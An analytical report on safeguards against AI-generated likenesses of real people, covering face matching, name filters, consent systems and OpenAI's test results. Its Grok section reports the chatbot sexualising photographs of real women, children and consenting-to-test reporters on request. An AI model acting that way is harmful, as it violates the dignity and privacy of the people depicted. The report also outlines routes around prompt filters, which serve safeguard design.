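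These tests are less informative about generated pictures than their scale might suggest. NIST's demographic study ran its searches with photographs that resembled visa portraits, with good lighting, a uniform pose and no glasses. Someone using an image generator may ask for sunglasses, candlelight and a partly hidden face. ROC, another face recognition company, noted in a 2025 talk hosted by NIST that the benchmarks were becoming saturated and that it was unclear what errors remained. A small difference between two top-ranked vendors is therefore a weak reason to choose one over the other for an image generator.

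### Tests on generated faces

Researchers often use face recognition to measure how well a generator draws people, so there is some evidence of how well recognition works on artificial faces. Verma and colleagues' automatic scores, for example, correlated closely with human ratings. The choice of recognition model also mattered. Their early experiments used Facenet, which was poor at telling apart individuals from certain demographic groups and gave those groups very different scores. They replaced it with a model from InsightFace, an open-source face analysis project, which worked well across groups.

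That correlation is encouraging, but it concerns how similar the generated pictures were to each celebrity. A filter instead has to decide whether one picture's best score among thousands of people is high enough to block it. A recogniser could rank likenesses in roughly the same order as people do and still produce too many false matches in a large gallery.

Another tool, the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, identifies famous faces. Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, used it to study a method for stopping Stable Diffusion from producing sexual images. To check whether the modified model could still draw ordinary pictures of people, they generated 2,750 pictures, 25 for each of 110 celebrities, and measured how often the detector recognised the right person. For their purpose, a high score was good because it meant the model could still draw those celebrities.

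A filter developer can't treat such a score as recall. If the detector fails to recognise an actor in a picture meant to show him, it may have made a mistake, or the generator may have drawn somebody who doesn't look like him. In the second case, the filter ought to let the picture through. To tell the two cases apart, people have to judge whether each picture is recognisable. Developers also need pictures of invented people to measure the false-alarm rate. A useful test of output face matching would include both sets of pictures and report results at the threshold the service intends to use.

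### Faces the search misses

Profile views are hard to match because much of the face is hidden and most reference photographs show people from the front. Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment*, a paper on NIST's 2020 results, reports that the company's algorithm ranked first on profile photographs but still missed 39 per cent of the people it should have found, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Performance has improved since then. According to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025), one vendor reported 66.6 per cent fewer errors on 90-degree profile searches than with its previous version. The two results come from different products, so they can't be combined into a current miss rate, but profiles evidently remain harder to match than portraits.

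Small faces contain little detail for the system to match. A politician's face in the third row of a crowd might occupy only a few dozen pixels, and generators often draw such faces poorly. The detector may miss the face. If it finds the face, enlarging the crop won't restore details that the generator never drew. This matters less when viewers can't recognise the politician either, but they may identify him from a banner, a uniform or the people around him, none of which is in the crop.

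A heavily stylised face, especially a caricature, is less likely to match the photographs in the gallery than a painting that keeps a politician's proportions. For a service that forbids only photorealistic likenesses, a match on a permitted cartoon is more awkward than a miss, because the service then needs another check to decide whether the picture looks like a photograph.

Face matching can't protect people who aren't in the gallery, whatever the threshold. If a user uploads a photograph of a former partner and produces a convincing likeness, a search of public figures will find no correct match. Some public figures may be missing too. If the gallery covers 80 per cent of the public figures in the pictures that a service wants to block, recall can't exceed 80 per cent even with a perfect recognition model. Vendors' reported accuracy doesn't include this loss, because it describes searches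 for people who are already in the gallery.

### Reducing the errors

Supporters of face matching have several answers to the problem of false alarms, the simplest of which is to raise the match threshold. In the illustrative example, lowering the false match rate from one in a million to one in 10 million would reduce false blocks from about 9,900 to about 1,000. The check would miss more public figures, but even if recall fell from 90 to 80 per cent, correct blocks would outnumber false ones by four to one.

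A smaller gallery has a similar effect. An operator might include only 1,000 people, chosen because fake pictures of them would be most harmful or because users try to depict them most often. Suppose those people account for 60 per cent of the forbidden pictures, and the recall values of 90 and 80 per cent now apply only to them. The results would be:

| Gallery | False match rate | Correct blocks | False blocks |
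|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people | 1 in 1 million | 4,500 | 9,900 |
| 10,000 people | 1 in 10 million | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 people | 1 in 1 million | 2,700 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 people | 1 in 10 million | 2,400 | 100 |

The recall and coverage values are invented, and a real operator would have to measure them. With these numbers, raising the threshold alone is better than reducing the gallery alone, which produces the same number of false blocks but catches 1,300 fewer forbidden pictures. If the 1,000 people accounted for 95 per cent of the forbidden pictures, the smaller gallery would be better. Comparing a face only with the person named in the prompt would reduce the gallery to one, but the check would miss anyone the prompt didn't name.

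Storing several photographs of each person raises recall, since a generated face only has to resemble one of them, but it also increases the number of comparisons. Five photographs each of 10,000 people would raise the false-alarm rate to 4.9 per cent if all the comparisons were independent. The real increase would be smaller, because a stranger who doesn't resemble one photograph of an actress probably doesn't resemble the others. To compensate, the operator could raise the threshold, average the five embeddings into one, or require two of the five photographs to match. Requiring two matches would reduce false alarms caused by a single misleading photograph, but it could miss a generated image of a politician at 30 if only one stored photograph shows him at that age.

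An operator can also look for gallery entries that cause an unusual number of false alarms. If 100,000 pictures of invented people produce 100 matches, and 40 of those matches are to the same singer, she may have a bad reference photograph or a common kind of face. Replacing the photograph, or raising the match threshold for her entry alone, would remove many false blocks without weakening protection for anyone else.

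A service could block pictures with very high match scores, release those with low ones and send only those near the threshold to a human reviewer. This would combine two approaches that NIST distinguishes. In automatic identification the system acts on any score above the threshold, while in investigation it gives a person the most similar candidates to compare. The reviewer would compare the generated picture with the reference photographs and decide whether an ordinary viewer would think it showed the same person. Review would also help with accidental resemblance, because some of the 9,900 "false" blocks might be such close likenesses that the service would want to stop them.

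The workload limits how often a service can review blocked pictures. At 30 seconds each, checking all 14,400 pictures blocked in the original example would take 120 hours for every million generated, and users expect their pictures within seconds or minutes. Reviewing only near matches or waiting for users to appeal would take less time, but appeals depend on users complaining about a picture they have never seen.

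## Alternatives to a gallery of public figures

Some people who want a check on the finished picture still object to a company storing the faces of thousands of politicians, actors and athletes. One alternative is a general image monitor that flags harmful pictures, whoever is in them. Another is to match faces only against those of people who have enrolled.

### Judging the scene

A face match can identify the person in a picture, but not whether the picture is acceptable. If Marta Keller, the invented minister, opens a bridge in one picture and takes a bribe in another, both could get the same similarity score. A service that wants to allow the first picture and block the second needs to check the scene as well, and supporters of a general monitor argue that a scene check is enough on its own. Their case is strongest for sexual images. A service that forbids these altogether doesn't need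 to know whether the woman in the picture is an actress, the user's former partner or not a real person. The monitor can therefore protect private people, whom a gallery of public figures leaves out.

A rule about harm may also block fewer innocent pictures. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour described a move from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm. She wrote that her team often caught itself asking whether people needed better memes when somebody could use them to hurt others. She thought the question was flawed because people shouldn't have to justify small everyday pleasures against hypothetical disasters.

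OpenAI tested a system built around a monitor for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI warned that, without safeguards, the new generator's realism could allow more convincing deepfakes. It wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures, ran them through the whole system and used an automated evaluation to sort the results. The category called "Other" includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. Images 2.5 has two models, Sunburst and Flare, and their results in this category were:

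| System | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5, Flare | 77.9% | 20.6% | 1.53% |
| Images 2.0 | 72.3% | 25.6% | 2.08% |

The last column gives a share of all the prompts, about three-quarters of which produced a harmless picture. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have led to a forbidden picture, the system stopped about 94 per cent of forbidden pictures with Sunburst, 93 per cent with Flare and 92 per cent with Images 2.0. Some blocks may have been unnecessary, but OpenAI gives no figure for false blocks in this test.

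The improvement over Images 2.0 could be chance. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the share of unsafe pictures shown, using McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only the prompts where their results differ. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts in each category, but the smallest numbers that fit the three percentages are 15, 14 and 19 unsafe pictures from a little over 900 prompts. A gap of four or five pictures is weak evidence, especially since OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors.

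The category also mixes fake depictions of real people with religious figures, religious satire, image-based requests and jailbreak attempts, which are prompts meant to get a system to ignore its rules. Anywhere from none to all of the unsafe pictures might therefore have been fake photographs of politicians. A separate "Political" category had lower rates (0.35 per cent for Sunburst and 0.71 per cent for Flare), but OpenAI doesn't report how many of those prompts involved an identifiable politician. The card describes no face gallery, so a good result on real people alone would have been useful evidence that a service can manage without one. For Images 2.0 OpenAI tested the prompt check and the image check separately, but for 2.5 it published only the combined result.

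### When the monitor doesn't know the face

Some pictures are harmful only because of who is in them. A picture of a woman in a suit slipping an envelope of cash into her handbag could be a still from a crime drama. If viewers recognise her as Marta Keller, the picture is a false accusation, but a monitor that doesn't recognise her is unlikely to block it.

A monitor trained on pictures from the internet will probably recognize a president more reliably than a small-town mayor, even though the mayor's voters know her face well. Without a gallery, the operator can't fix this by adding one embedding of her face. It could retrain the monitor or supply photographs of her to compare with each picture, but supplying photographs would mean starting to build a gallery.

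Even when the monitor doesn't recognise a face, a typed name or an uploaded press photograph may reveal that the person is real. The difficult case is a picture of someone the monitor doesn't recognise, made from a description alone. This may be fairly rare, because the generators that Yang and colleagues tested drew very famous people more reliably than less famous ones. If the monitor and the generator were trained on similar pictures, many of the people the monitor fails to recognise will probably be people the generator can't draw unaided, but an operator would have to test this.

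A more cautious service could treat every photorealistic person in an incriminating scene as real. This would protect the mayor but also prevent a novelist from illustrating an arrest.

### Permission from the person depicted

An actor may object to appearing in a stranger's video even if the video is harmless. A monitor that looks for harm doesn't address this objection, but a system that depicts only people who have enrolled does. OpenAI built its video app Sora around such a system, and the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) sets out the rules at the app's launch on 30 September 2025. Users enrolled through the "characters" feature, then called "cameo". OpenAI committed to blocking videos of all other real people, and the app did not support making videos of public figures from text. It also restricted uploads of images that showed a photorealistic person, which removed the easiest way to bring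 in a private individual's face.

According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), people who enrolled could withdraw access at any time. They could see every video that included them, even other users' drafts, and delete any they disliked. They could also set preferences for how they appeared, such as always wearing a fedora.

Enrolment works better for permitting faces than for blocking them. When a user chooses an enrolled friend, the service can check that friend's permission, and it can confirm that the right person appears in the video by comparing the face with only one set of stored data. But Sora's rules allowed invented people and barred public figures who hadn't enrolled, such as a senator, and a gallery of enrolled people can't distinguish between them because neither would match anyone in it. OpenAI therefore needed another way to recognise public figures. Its card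 describes classifiers and a reasoning monitor that checked the videos, but it doesn't explain how they identified anyone.

OpenAI's card also gives no test result for videos whose only fault was that the person in them hadn't consented. The company generated videos from thousands of adversarial prompts, using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which normally means one not trained to refuse requests, and measured how well the app's safety checks handled them. The checks were good at detecting harmful scenes. They caught 98.4 per cent of forbidden sexual videos that used a person's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4 per cent of the acceptable videos in that category. For sexual content without a likeness, they caught 96.0 per cent and wrongly blocked 3.8 per cent.

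Users of OpenAI's Sora app made deepfakes of living and dead celebrities despite the rules in place at launch. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to criticism by requiring celebrities' express consent, and that the restrictions made the app less popular.

In March 2026 OpenAI loosened a different rule and began letting people make videos from photographs of friends and family. Users first had to attest that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter safety rules to these videos than to those made with characters, but it now relied on users to tell the truth about consent. Someone who wants to misuse a photograph of a former partner can falsely attest that the person consented.

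The new rule lasted about a month. News of Sora's closure came the day after OpenAI published the rule, and the web and app versions ended on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) pointed to Sora's heavy use of computing power at a time when AI companies were short of it, so the closure is weak evidence against asking for consent.

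### When silence counts as permission

ChatGPT's image generator had the opposite default to Sora's in 2025. Sora, at least officially, would not depict a politician who had done nothing, while ChatGPT would unless he joined OpenAI's opt-out list, which was open to anyone its models could depict. An opt-out default protects only people who know about the list and join it. To enforce an objection by face matching, OpenAI would also have to hold face data about the person who objected.

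A list of people the model can depict also does little to protect someone whose likeness comes only from an uploaded photograph. The software developer Simon Willison had the generator edit a photograph of himself. He reported in *Introducing 4o image generation* that the result garbled the writing on his T-shirt and gave him an extra earphone, but was still "very clearly me".

In July 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, applied an opt-out to ordinary people as well. Its new image generator, Muse Image, let users include any adult's likeness in a picture by tagging that person's public Instagram account in the prompt. Meta didn't notify people when somebody did this, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Those who objected had to change a setting. The news site Common Dreams, citing Wired, reported that it was in a menu called "Sharing and reuse", with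 separate switches for posts and for Reels, Instagram's short videos.

A tag avoids the problem of different people sharing a name like John Smith, because each account name is unique. But a tag identifies an account rather than a face, and an adult's public account may contain many pictures of friends and children who never gave consent.

The advocacy group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. CAA, a Hollywood talent agency, wanted "clear, documented consent" before anyone used a person's likeness, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to opt out. Meta replied that Muse Image had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. IBTimes UK's *Hollywood Vs Zuckerberg* reports that Meta also said it automatically excluded private accounts and those of under-18s, and described the opt-out for adults as simple.

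CAA objected to harmless pictures as well as harmful ones, so Meta's reply about harmful pictures didn't answer its objection. Even perfect monitoring would not have satisfied the agency. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that SAG-AFTRA went further and called anything short of a clear opt-in unacceptable.

Meta withdrew the tagging feature on 10 July, three days after launch. It acknowledged in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark", and the union welcomed the decision. However, Muse Image remained available and still accepts photographs, so a user may be able to save a picture from a public account and upload it.

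### Matching enrolled faces on YouTube

YouTube's likeness detection already searches uploaded videos for the faces of enrolled people. It shows what enrolment involves and what can happen after a match, but not how well a filter inside a generator would work, because it checks videos after they are made.

To enrol, an adult with a YouTube channel supplies a government identity document and a short selfie video, and YouTube may take up to five days to verify them. YouTube then builds a template of the person's face from the selfie and the person's own videos, and searches each new upload once. The system has to detect every face in an upload, including children's, to find the enrolled ones. YouTube says it immediately discards the data on other faces and can't identify those people. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the search doesn't cover older videos.

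The identity check stops people from enrolling someone else's face, a risk that a gallery compiled by the company wouldn't have. Without the check, an opponent could enrol a politician's face and approve fakes of the politician, or a fan could enrol it and complain about every joke made about the politician. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* says that people are verified first to protect against abuse.

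After a match, the enrolled person reviews the video and can ask YouTube to remove it. YouTube then considers whether the video is parody or satire, among other things. Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block the video completely. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists four grounds on which the uploader can dispute the claim: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; the video wasn't altered or made with AI; or the person isn't in it. The last ground gives uploaders a remedy for false matches. YouTube hasn't disclosed how many disputes succeed.

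Most matches may not bother the person concerned. In March 2026 YouTube said that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal over the previous year. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, described most of what the tool found as "fairly benign or additive to their overall business", according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). YouTube was describing its own product and gave no figures, and people who earn their living from online attention may mind such videos less than most people would. But if its account is roughly right, a generator that blocked every match would stop many pictures that the people in them don't mind. The generator can't wait for an enrolled person to review each picture, so that person would have to set rules in advance, much as Sora's users did.

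YouTube has opened the tool in stages, first to creators in its revenue-sharing programme in October 2025, then to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026, and to all adult creators in May. Android Authority reports that there are effectively no strict requirements for who counts as a creator. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that YouTube announced in September that it was adding voice matching to improve accuracy. A separate tool for singers' voices followed in December, according to *How recording artists are combating deepfakes on YouTube* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). A still picture contains no voice, so an image generator would have to rely on the face.

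As more people enrol, the gallery grows and produces more false alarms, as a large gallery of celebrities would. On YouTube, a false match usually puts an irrelevant video in somebody's review list. In a generator that blocks automatically, the user would not get the picture.

### People who never enrol

A schoolteacher whose pupils make a fake photograph of her has probably never enrolled with the image generator they used, and may not have heard of it. Enrolling with one company doesn't protect her from another company's generator unless the two share their data. Her pupils can't use YouTube's tool to protect themselves, because it is open only to adults. The tool also isn't available in every country.

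If YouTube's search misses a fake of an enrolled person, that person can report the video through YouTube's privacy complaint process, but they have to find it first. A picture from an image generator may circulate only in a private chat, where the person it depicts, such as a teacher, might not see it until many others have.

A service could partly protect people missing from the gallery by accepting photographs only of people who have enrolled their faces. Pupils could no longer upload an unenrolled teacher's staff portrait, but a user also couldn't put a grandmother in a birthday picture until she enrolled. A stricter service could block every generated face that doesn't match an enrolled person, but it then couldn't depict invented people.

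A general monitor could protect the teacher without enrolling her if the picture were sexual or violent. It would be much less likely to catch a fake photograph of her drinking beer with two young men, which looks innocent to anyone who doesn't know that they are her pupils.

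## What each check catches and what both miss

A name filter and output face matching can each block a picture when the user types a famous person's name correctly and the generator draws a good likeness. Running both is worthwhile only if one catches pictures the other misses, which depends largely on how the user got the likeness.

### Seven routes to a likeness

The table assumes that a service wants to block public figures and has put the same people in its blocklist and its gallery.

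| Route to the likeness | Name filter | Output face matching |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | Catches listed names, and some namesakes | Catches good likenesses of people in the gallery |
| Misspelled name | Catches some, but also blocks similar names | Works as it does for an exact name |
| Description without a name | A plain list misses it; a language model may catch it | Catches it if the likeness is close enough |
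| Uploaded photograph | Misses it unless the text identifies the person | Catches people in the gallery |
| Resemblance nobody requested | Has nothing to find | Catches close resemblances, including chance ones |
| Caricature | Catches a typed name, whatever the style | Often misses it |
| Private person | Misses it, because the name isn't listed | Misses it, because the face isn't stored |

The rows can overlap. A user may type a name and upload a photograph, for example, and a caricature can start from either.

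A name filter works best when the prompt spells the name correctly. Face matching is better at distinguishing people who share a name, but it may miss Marta Keller, the invented minister, when she is in profile or far from the camera. The name filter is therefore usually more dependable when her name is spelled correctly.

A misspelling matters only if the generator still depicts the intended person, as Stable Diffusion did with both spellings of Thandiwe Newton's first name. If the picture shows somebody else, the service can release it. A service with a good face check could therefore loosen its name filter to allow more near misses, and stop refusing requests about people called Maria Keller.

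A prompt that vaguely describes the minister instead of naming her may produce a face that only partly resembles her, which the face check is more likely to miss. That does no harm if viewers wouldn't recognise her either, but they may still recognise her from her clothes or the setting.

When a user uploads a photograph of someone, the prompt may contain no name to filter, but matching the face in the output may be unusually easy. If the user asks the generator to change only the background or the clothes, the face may stay almost the same as in the original photograph.

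If the generator draws a public figure nobody requested, only a check on the image can catch it. Face matching will also block some images that resemble a public figure by chance.

Caricature is difficult for both checks. A simple name filter blocks "Marta Keller" whether the user wants a fake photograph or a cartoon, although a language model could take the word "cartoon" into account. Face matching will often miss the cartoon, which is a failure only if the rule covers every recognisable likeness rather than just photorealistic pictures. A service with the narrower rule may want a separate check for realism, but that check will also make mistakes. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that a classifier meant to flag realistic pictures of children and ignore drawn or animated ones wrongly flagged 323 of 1,050 fictitious children (about 31 per cent), compared with 36 of 1,370 realistic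 adults.

A private person is in neither the blocklist nor the face gallery, so adding face matching to the name filter does not protect them. The gap matters most when the user uploads a photograph of the person, since generators can't draw most private people from a name alone.

### Grok and the photographs already on X

Users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had little need for names when they asked it to alter pictures of real people. According to Fortune (2026), Grok apparently began in late December 2025 to grant large numbers of requests to modify pictures that other people had posted. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) describes a musician in Rio de Janeiro who posted a photograph of herself on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw that users were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini. They didn't need to name her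 because her photograph was in the post they were replying to.

For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3 per cent were replies, and in 97.5 per cent of those replies the original post was someone else's. Many users only wanted a question answered, but at least a quarter of the mentions were requests for a picture. The most common words in those requests included "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini".

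Bouchaud also examined 20,000 pictures that Grok generated in the same week. Google's Gemini model identified a public figure in only 6 per cent of them, although 94 per cent showed a person. Bouchaud concluded that the vast majority probably showed ordinary users or influencers with a small following. If Gemini recognises public figures about as well as a face gallery would, face matching against public figures would have found no match in more than nine out of ten pictures. A larger gallery would have found somewhat more matches, since Gemini must have missed some minor celebrities.

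A face check would have been reasonable for the remaining 6 per cent, which included more than 350 people. About a third were political figures, and the people who appeared most often were Donald Trump, Elon Musk and several footballers. Bouchaud saw no sign that Grok had any safeguard against depicting politicians.

Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January over sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January. X said it had introduced countermeasures, which seem to have had some effect on X itself. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update to Bouchaud's report, found that the share of pictures showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from around half to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. Users could still get far more explicit pictures from Grok's own website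 and app.

Nine reporters then tested whether Grok would still sexualise people without their consent under the new restrictions. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that they submitted fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and that Grok produced sexualised pictures in 45 of the first 55 attempts. The security company Malwarebytes, citing Reuters, reports that Grok did so in 29 of 43 attempts in a second round later in January. It adds that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts.

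Those refusals probably didn't depend on recognising anyone, because few galleries of public figures would include the reporters. The prompts were also fairly easy to refuse, because many of them said that the person was vulnerable or had not consented, which a text check can easily detect. If a user leaves that out, the check has less evidence that the request is harmful.

The episode had consequences well beyond January. In December, the week an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated the Commission's investigation as a test of European enforcement.

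### OpenAI's tests on public figures in 2023

OpenAI's tests of DALL·E 3 are three years old, but they deal specifically with public figures. Its published results for newer generators don't separate public figures from other subjects. Before launch, OpenAI gave an early version of DALL·E 3 to a small group of users and analysed more than 100,000 of their requests. It found about 3,500 pictures of public figures, less than 2.6 per cent of the total. Some of these people appeared even though the user hadn't named them, but OpenAI doesn't give a separate count of those cases.

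OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards. In one of two tests that followed, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts asking for public figures. OpenAI used a classifier to find the pictures that contained faces, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images identified the people, and human reviewers checked the labels. Public figures appeared in 2.5 per cent of the pictures from the early version and in none from the launch version.

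The 2.5 per cent is surprisingly low for prompts that explicitly asked for public figures, especially as OpenAI wrote that the early version could "reliably" draw them. ChatGPT may already have been refusing or rewriting many of the requests, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. A result of zero doesn't rule out rare failures. If each prompt produced one picture and the true failure rate was 0.6 per cent, a test with 500 prompts would still show no failures about one time in 20.

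The second test was closer to real use. OpenAI took 500 prompts from the early users that it already knew were likely to produce public figures, even though they asked for them less explicitly. ChatGPT refused 33.8 per cent, and the image generation component refused another 29.0 per cent. About 0.7 per cent resulted in a public figure, which leaves about 36.5 per cent that produced pictures without one. (Since 0.7 per cent of 500 is three and a half, OpenAI may have counted more than one picture for some prompts.)

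The output check may not account for all of the 29.0 per cent, which is about 44 per cent of the prompts that ChatGPT had let through. OpenAI attributes these refusals to the image generation component, "such as the output classifier mitigation", which could include other safeguards. The blocklist, for example, may have stopped some prompts before DALL·E 3 drew anything. OpenAI also doesn't say how many of the refused prompts would have produced a public figure. The test therefore measures the performance of all the safeguards together, but not the output classifier's recall or its rate of false blocks.

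Other parts of the same document explain why OpenAI wanted checks at both points. Its testers found that harmless words could produce forbidden pictures, a problem OpenAI called "visual synonyms" and treated as a weakness of checks on text. OpenAI found the opposite error when it built its classifier for sexual images. It first labelled the training pictures by running a text filter on their prompts, but found that prompts the filter flagged as unsafe could produce safe pictures.

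The picture classifier could also miss offensive material that filled only a small part of a picture. It caught 31 of 64 difficult images, many of them of this kind. After OpenAI trained it on pictures with small offensive patches pasted in, it caught 41. Examining three overlapping crops of each picture instead of only the centre raised the total to 50. A general check for public figures could similarly miss a small face in a crowd. Face matching partly avoids this problem because it crops each face before comparing it.

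### How two checks divided the work in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI published a test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 that measured the prompt check and the image check separately. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and generated one picture from each. An automated grader judged every picture ten times, and the consensus was that 685 broke OpenAI's policies. OpenAI then worked out which of the 685 each check would have caught on its own. This was possible because the generator produced pictures even for prompts that the prompt check would have blocked, so the image check could be tested on those too.

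The prompt check caught 529 of the 685 pictures and the image check caught 598. At least one check caught 658, so both caught 529 + 598 − 658 = 469. Only the image check caught another 129, only the prompt check caught another 60, and neither caught the remaining 27.

OpenAI repeated the test in thinking mode, and the same subtraction gives the second column:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
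| Forbidden pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Both checks caught | 469 | 173 |
| Only the image check caught | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt check caught | 60 | 49 |
| Neither caught | 27 | 58 |
| Neither, if misses were unrelated | about 20 | about 56 |

Each check evidently caught pictures that the other missed. In standard mode, a service with only the prompt check would have shown users 156 of the forbidden pictures. Adding the image check cuts this to 27, a reduction of 83 per cent. Adding the prompt check to the image check helps less, but still cuts the number from 87 to 27.

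The last row of the table shows whether the two checks tend to miss the same pictures. In standard mode, the image check missed 12.7 per cent of all the forbidden pictures. If its misses were unrelated to those of the prompt check, it would have missed the same share of the 156 pictures that got past the prompt check, or about 20. It missed 27. The excess suggests that some pictures were hard for both checks, although the gap is on the borderline of what chance could produce. In thinking mode, the image check missed 58, practically the same as the expected 56.

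Forbidden pictures that got past both checks made up about 0.9 per cent of all pictures generated in standard mode and 0.8 per cent in thinking mode. These shares are similar because thinking mode produced fewer forbidden pictures, although the two checks together caught only 87.5 per cent of them, compared with 96.1 per cent in standard mode. OpenAI had trained thinking mode to turn forbidden requests into harmless pictures, and 6.7 per cent of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0 per cent in standard mode. The prompt check had the largest drop in recall, from 77.2 per cent in standard mode to 47.8 per cent in thinking mode. The obvious requests may have been the easiest to make safe, which would have left the checks with fewer but harder cases.

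The thinking-mode figures also contain less information than the same number of pictures from different prompts would. The first run produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI reran the same prompts until it had 6,944 pictures. Several of the 464 forbidden pictures may therefore come from the same prompt, and a prompt that gets past both checks once may well do so again.

The test is evidence about face matching only by analogy. It covers all of OpenAI's policy categories, including violence and sexual content, and gives no separate result for real people. Its image check was a general monitor with no documented gallery of faces to match against. The test also doesn't report how many harmless images the second check would have blocked.

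A name filter and a face gallery might work together better than OpenAI's two checks did, because a misspelling that defeats the name filter shouldn't make the face harder to match. But they share a serious weakness if the operator builds both from the same list of people, because both will miss anyone who isn't on it. An operator could find out which effect is larger with OpenAI's method, by running a test with blocking turned off and recording what each check would have done.

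### When the second check added almost nothing

OpenAI had published a much less encouraging comparison in December 2024, for the first public version of Sora. The company tested the safeguards against nudity and suggestive content with samples that should have been blocked. The input checks stopped 97.25 per cent of them, and the output checks raised the total to 97.59 per cent.

That is an improvement of about a third of a percentage point. OpenAI gives the sample size only as roughly 200 per category, and an improvement that small would be less than one sample out of 200. The two percentages are consistent with a total of 291 samples, of which eight got past the input checks and seven still got through at the end. If those counts are right, the output check blocked only one additional sample.

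Sora's output check had little left to catch, because its input checks missed fewer than 3 per cent of the forbidden samples, whereas the prompt check in the Images 2.0 test missed nearly a quarter of the forbidden pictures. Sora's output check seems to have stopped one of the eight samples that reached it, while the image check in Images 2.0 stopped 129 of 156. Those eight samples may have been borderline cases that are also hard to catch by checking the video. With so few samples, Sora's rate is too uncertain to support a general conclusion about output checks.

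How well these checks block nudity is also a poor predictor of how well they block likenesses. A user who wants a nude video usually has to ask for one in words that a prompt filter can recognise. But someone who wants a fake video of a politician can upload a photograph and write a harmless-sounding prompt, so output face matching would have to catch many more videos that the prompt filter missed.

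OpenAI gave Sora a monitor meant to flag potentially harmful deepfakes, so that videos of recognisable people would receive close review. A "Likeness Misuse" filter flagged prompts that tried to change or depict people in harmful or misleading ways, and the output classifiers included a specialised filter for the same purpose. OpenAI also expected its prompt rewriting to make Sora less likely to depict a private individual named in a request. It published no accuracy figures for any of these measures.

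The closest result concerns deceptive election content. On about 500 synthetic prompts, OpenAI's filter had a recall of 98.23 per cent and a precision of 88.80 per cent, so about one flag in nine was a mistake. That proportion would probably be higher in ordinary use, where few requests are about faking an election. The filter looked for fraudulent or illegal activity in text and video, so its high score shows that it could recognise a scene of ballot stuffing, but doesn't show whether it could recognise the politician doing it.

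OpenAI's outside testers found that it needed stronger filters to stop users from turning harmless uploads into sexual or violent videos or deepfakes, a weakness that resembles the later trouble with Grok. In response, OpenAI gave some of its filters the uploaded image, the prompt and the output together, and applied stricter thresholds to uploads than to text. It also let only some users upload pictures of people at first, a restriction that doesn't require judging who is in the photograph.

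### People on neither list

Grok's users worked with whatever photographs appeared on X, so a study of a forum where people ask strangers to make sexual fakes shows more directly whom they want to target. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 80,366 posts from 4chan's "Adult Requests" board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. They identified 16,876 requests for such fakes, of which 12,615 (74.75 per cent) were for people who were not celebrities.

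A typical request consisted of an ordinary photograph of the target and a text description of the desired result. When the target was well known, some requesters gave a name instead. This fits the routes in the table above, since a name is useful for a celebrity whose pictures are widely available but nearly useless for a colleague or former classmate.

Cui and colleagues also found 24,105 finished pictures and videos on the board, and 55.78 per cent of them showed non-celebrities. The share was higher for videos (60.26 per cent) than for pictures (53.47 per cent). The researchers attribute this to tools that can animate a single photograph, whereas earlier methods needed about 20 clear photographs of the target.

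These proportions depend on an imperfect classifier. The researchers first tried one trained on a fixed set of famous people, which classified only 68 of 100 test images correctly. They replaced it with two Gemini agents, one to identify the person and one to check the first agent's answer, because a single agent too often mistook ordinary people for celebrities. The pair classified 88 of the 100 images correctly. With that error rate, the narrow majority among finished items is not secure, since it would disappear if about 10 per cent of the items labelled as non-celebrities actually showed celebrities. The majority among requests is much safer, because it would disappear only if a third of the non-celebrity labels were wrong.

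The researchers also defined "celebrity" broadly, including any influencer with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. Few operators would put all such people in a gallery, so the share of targets outside a realistic gallery is larger than the headline figures suggest.

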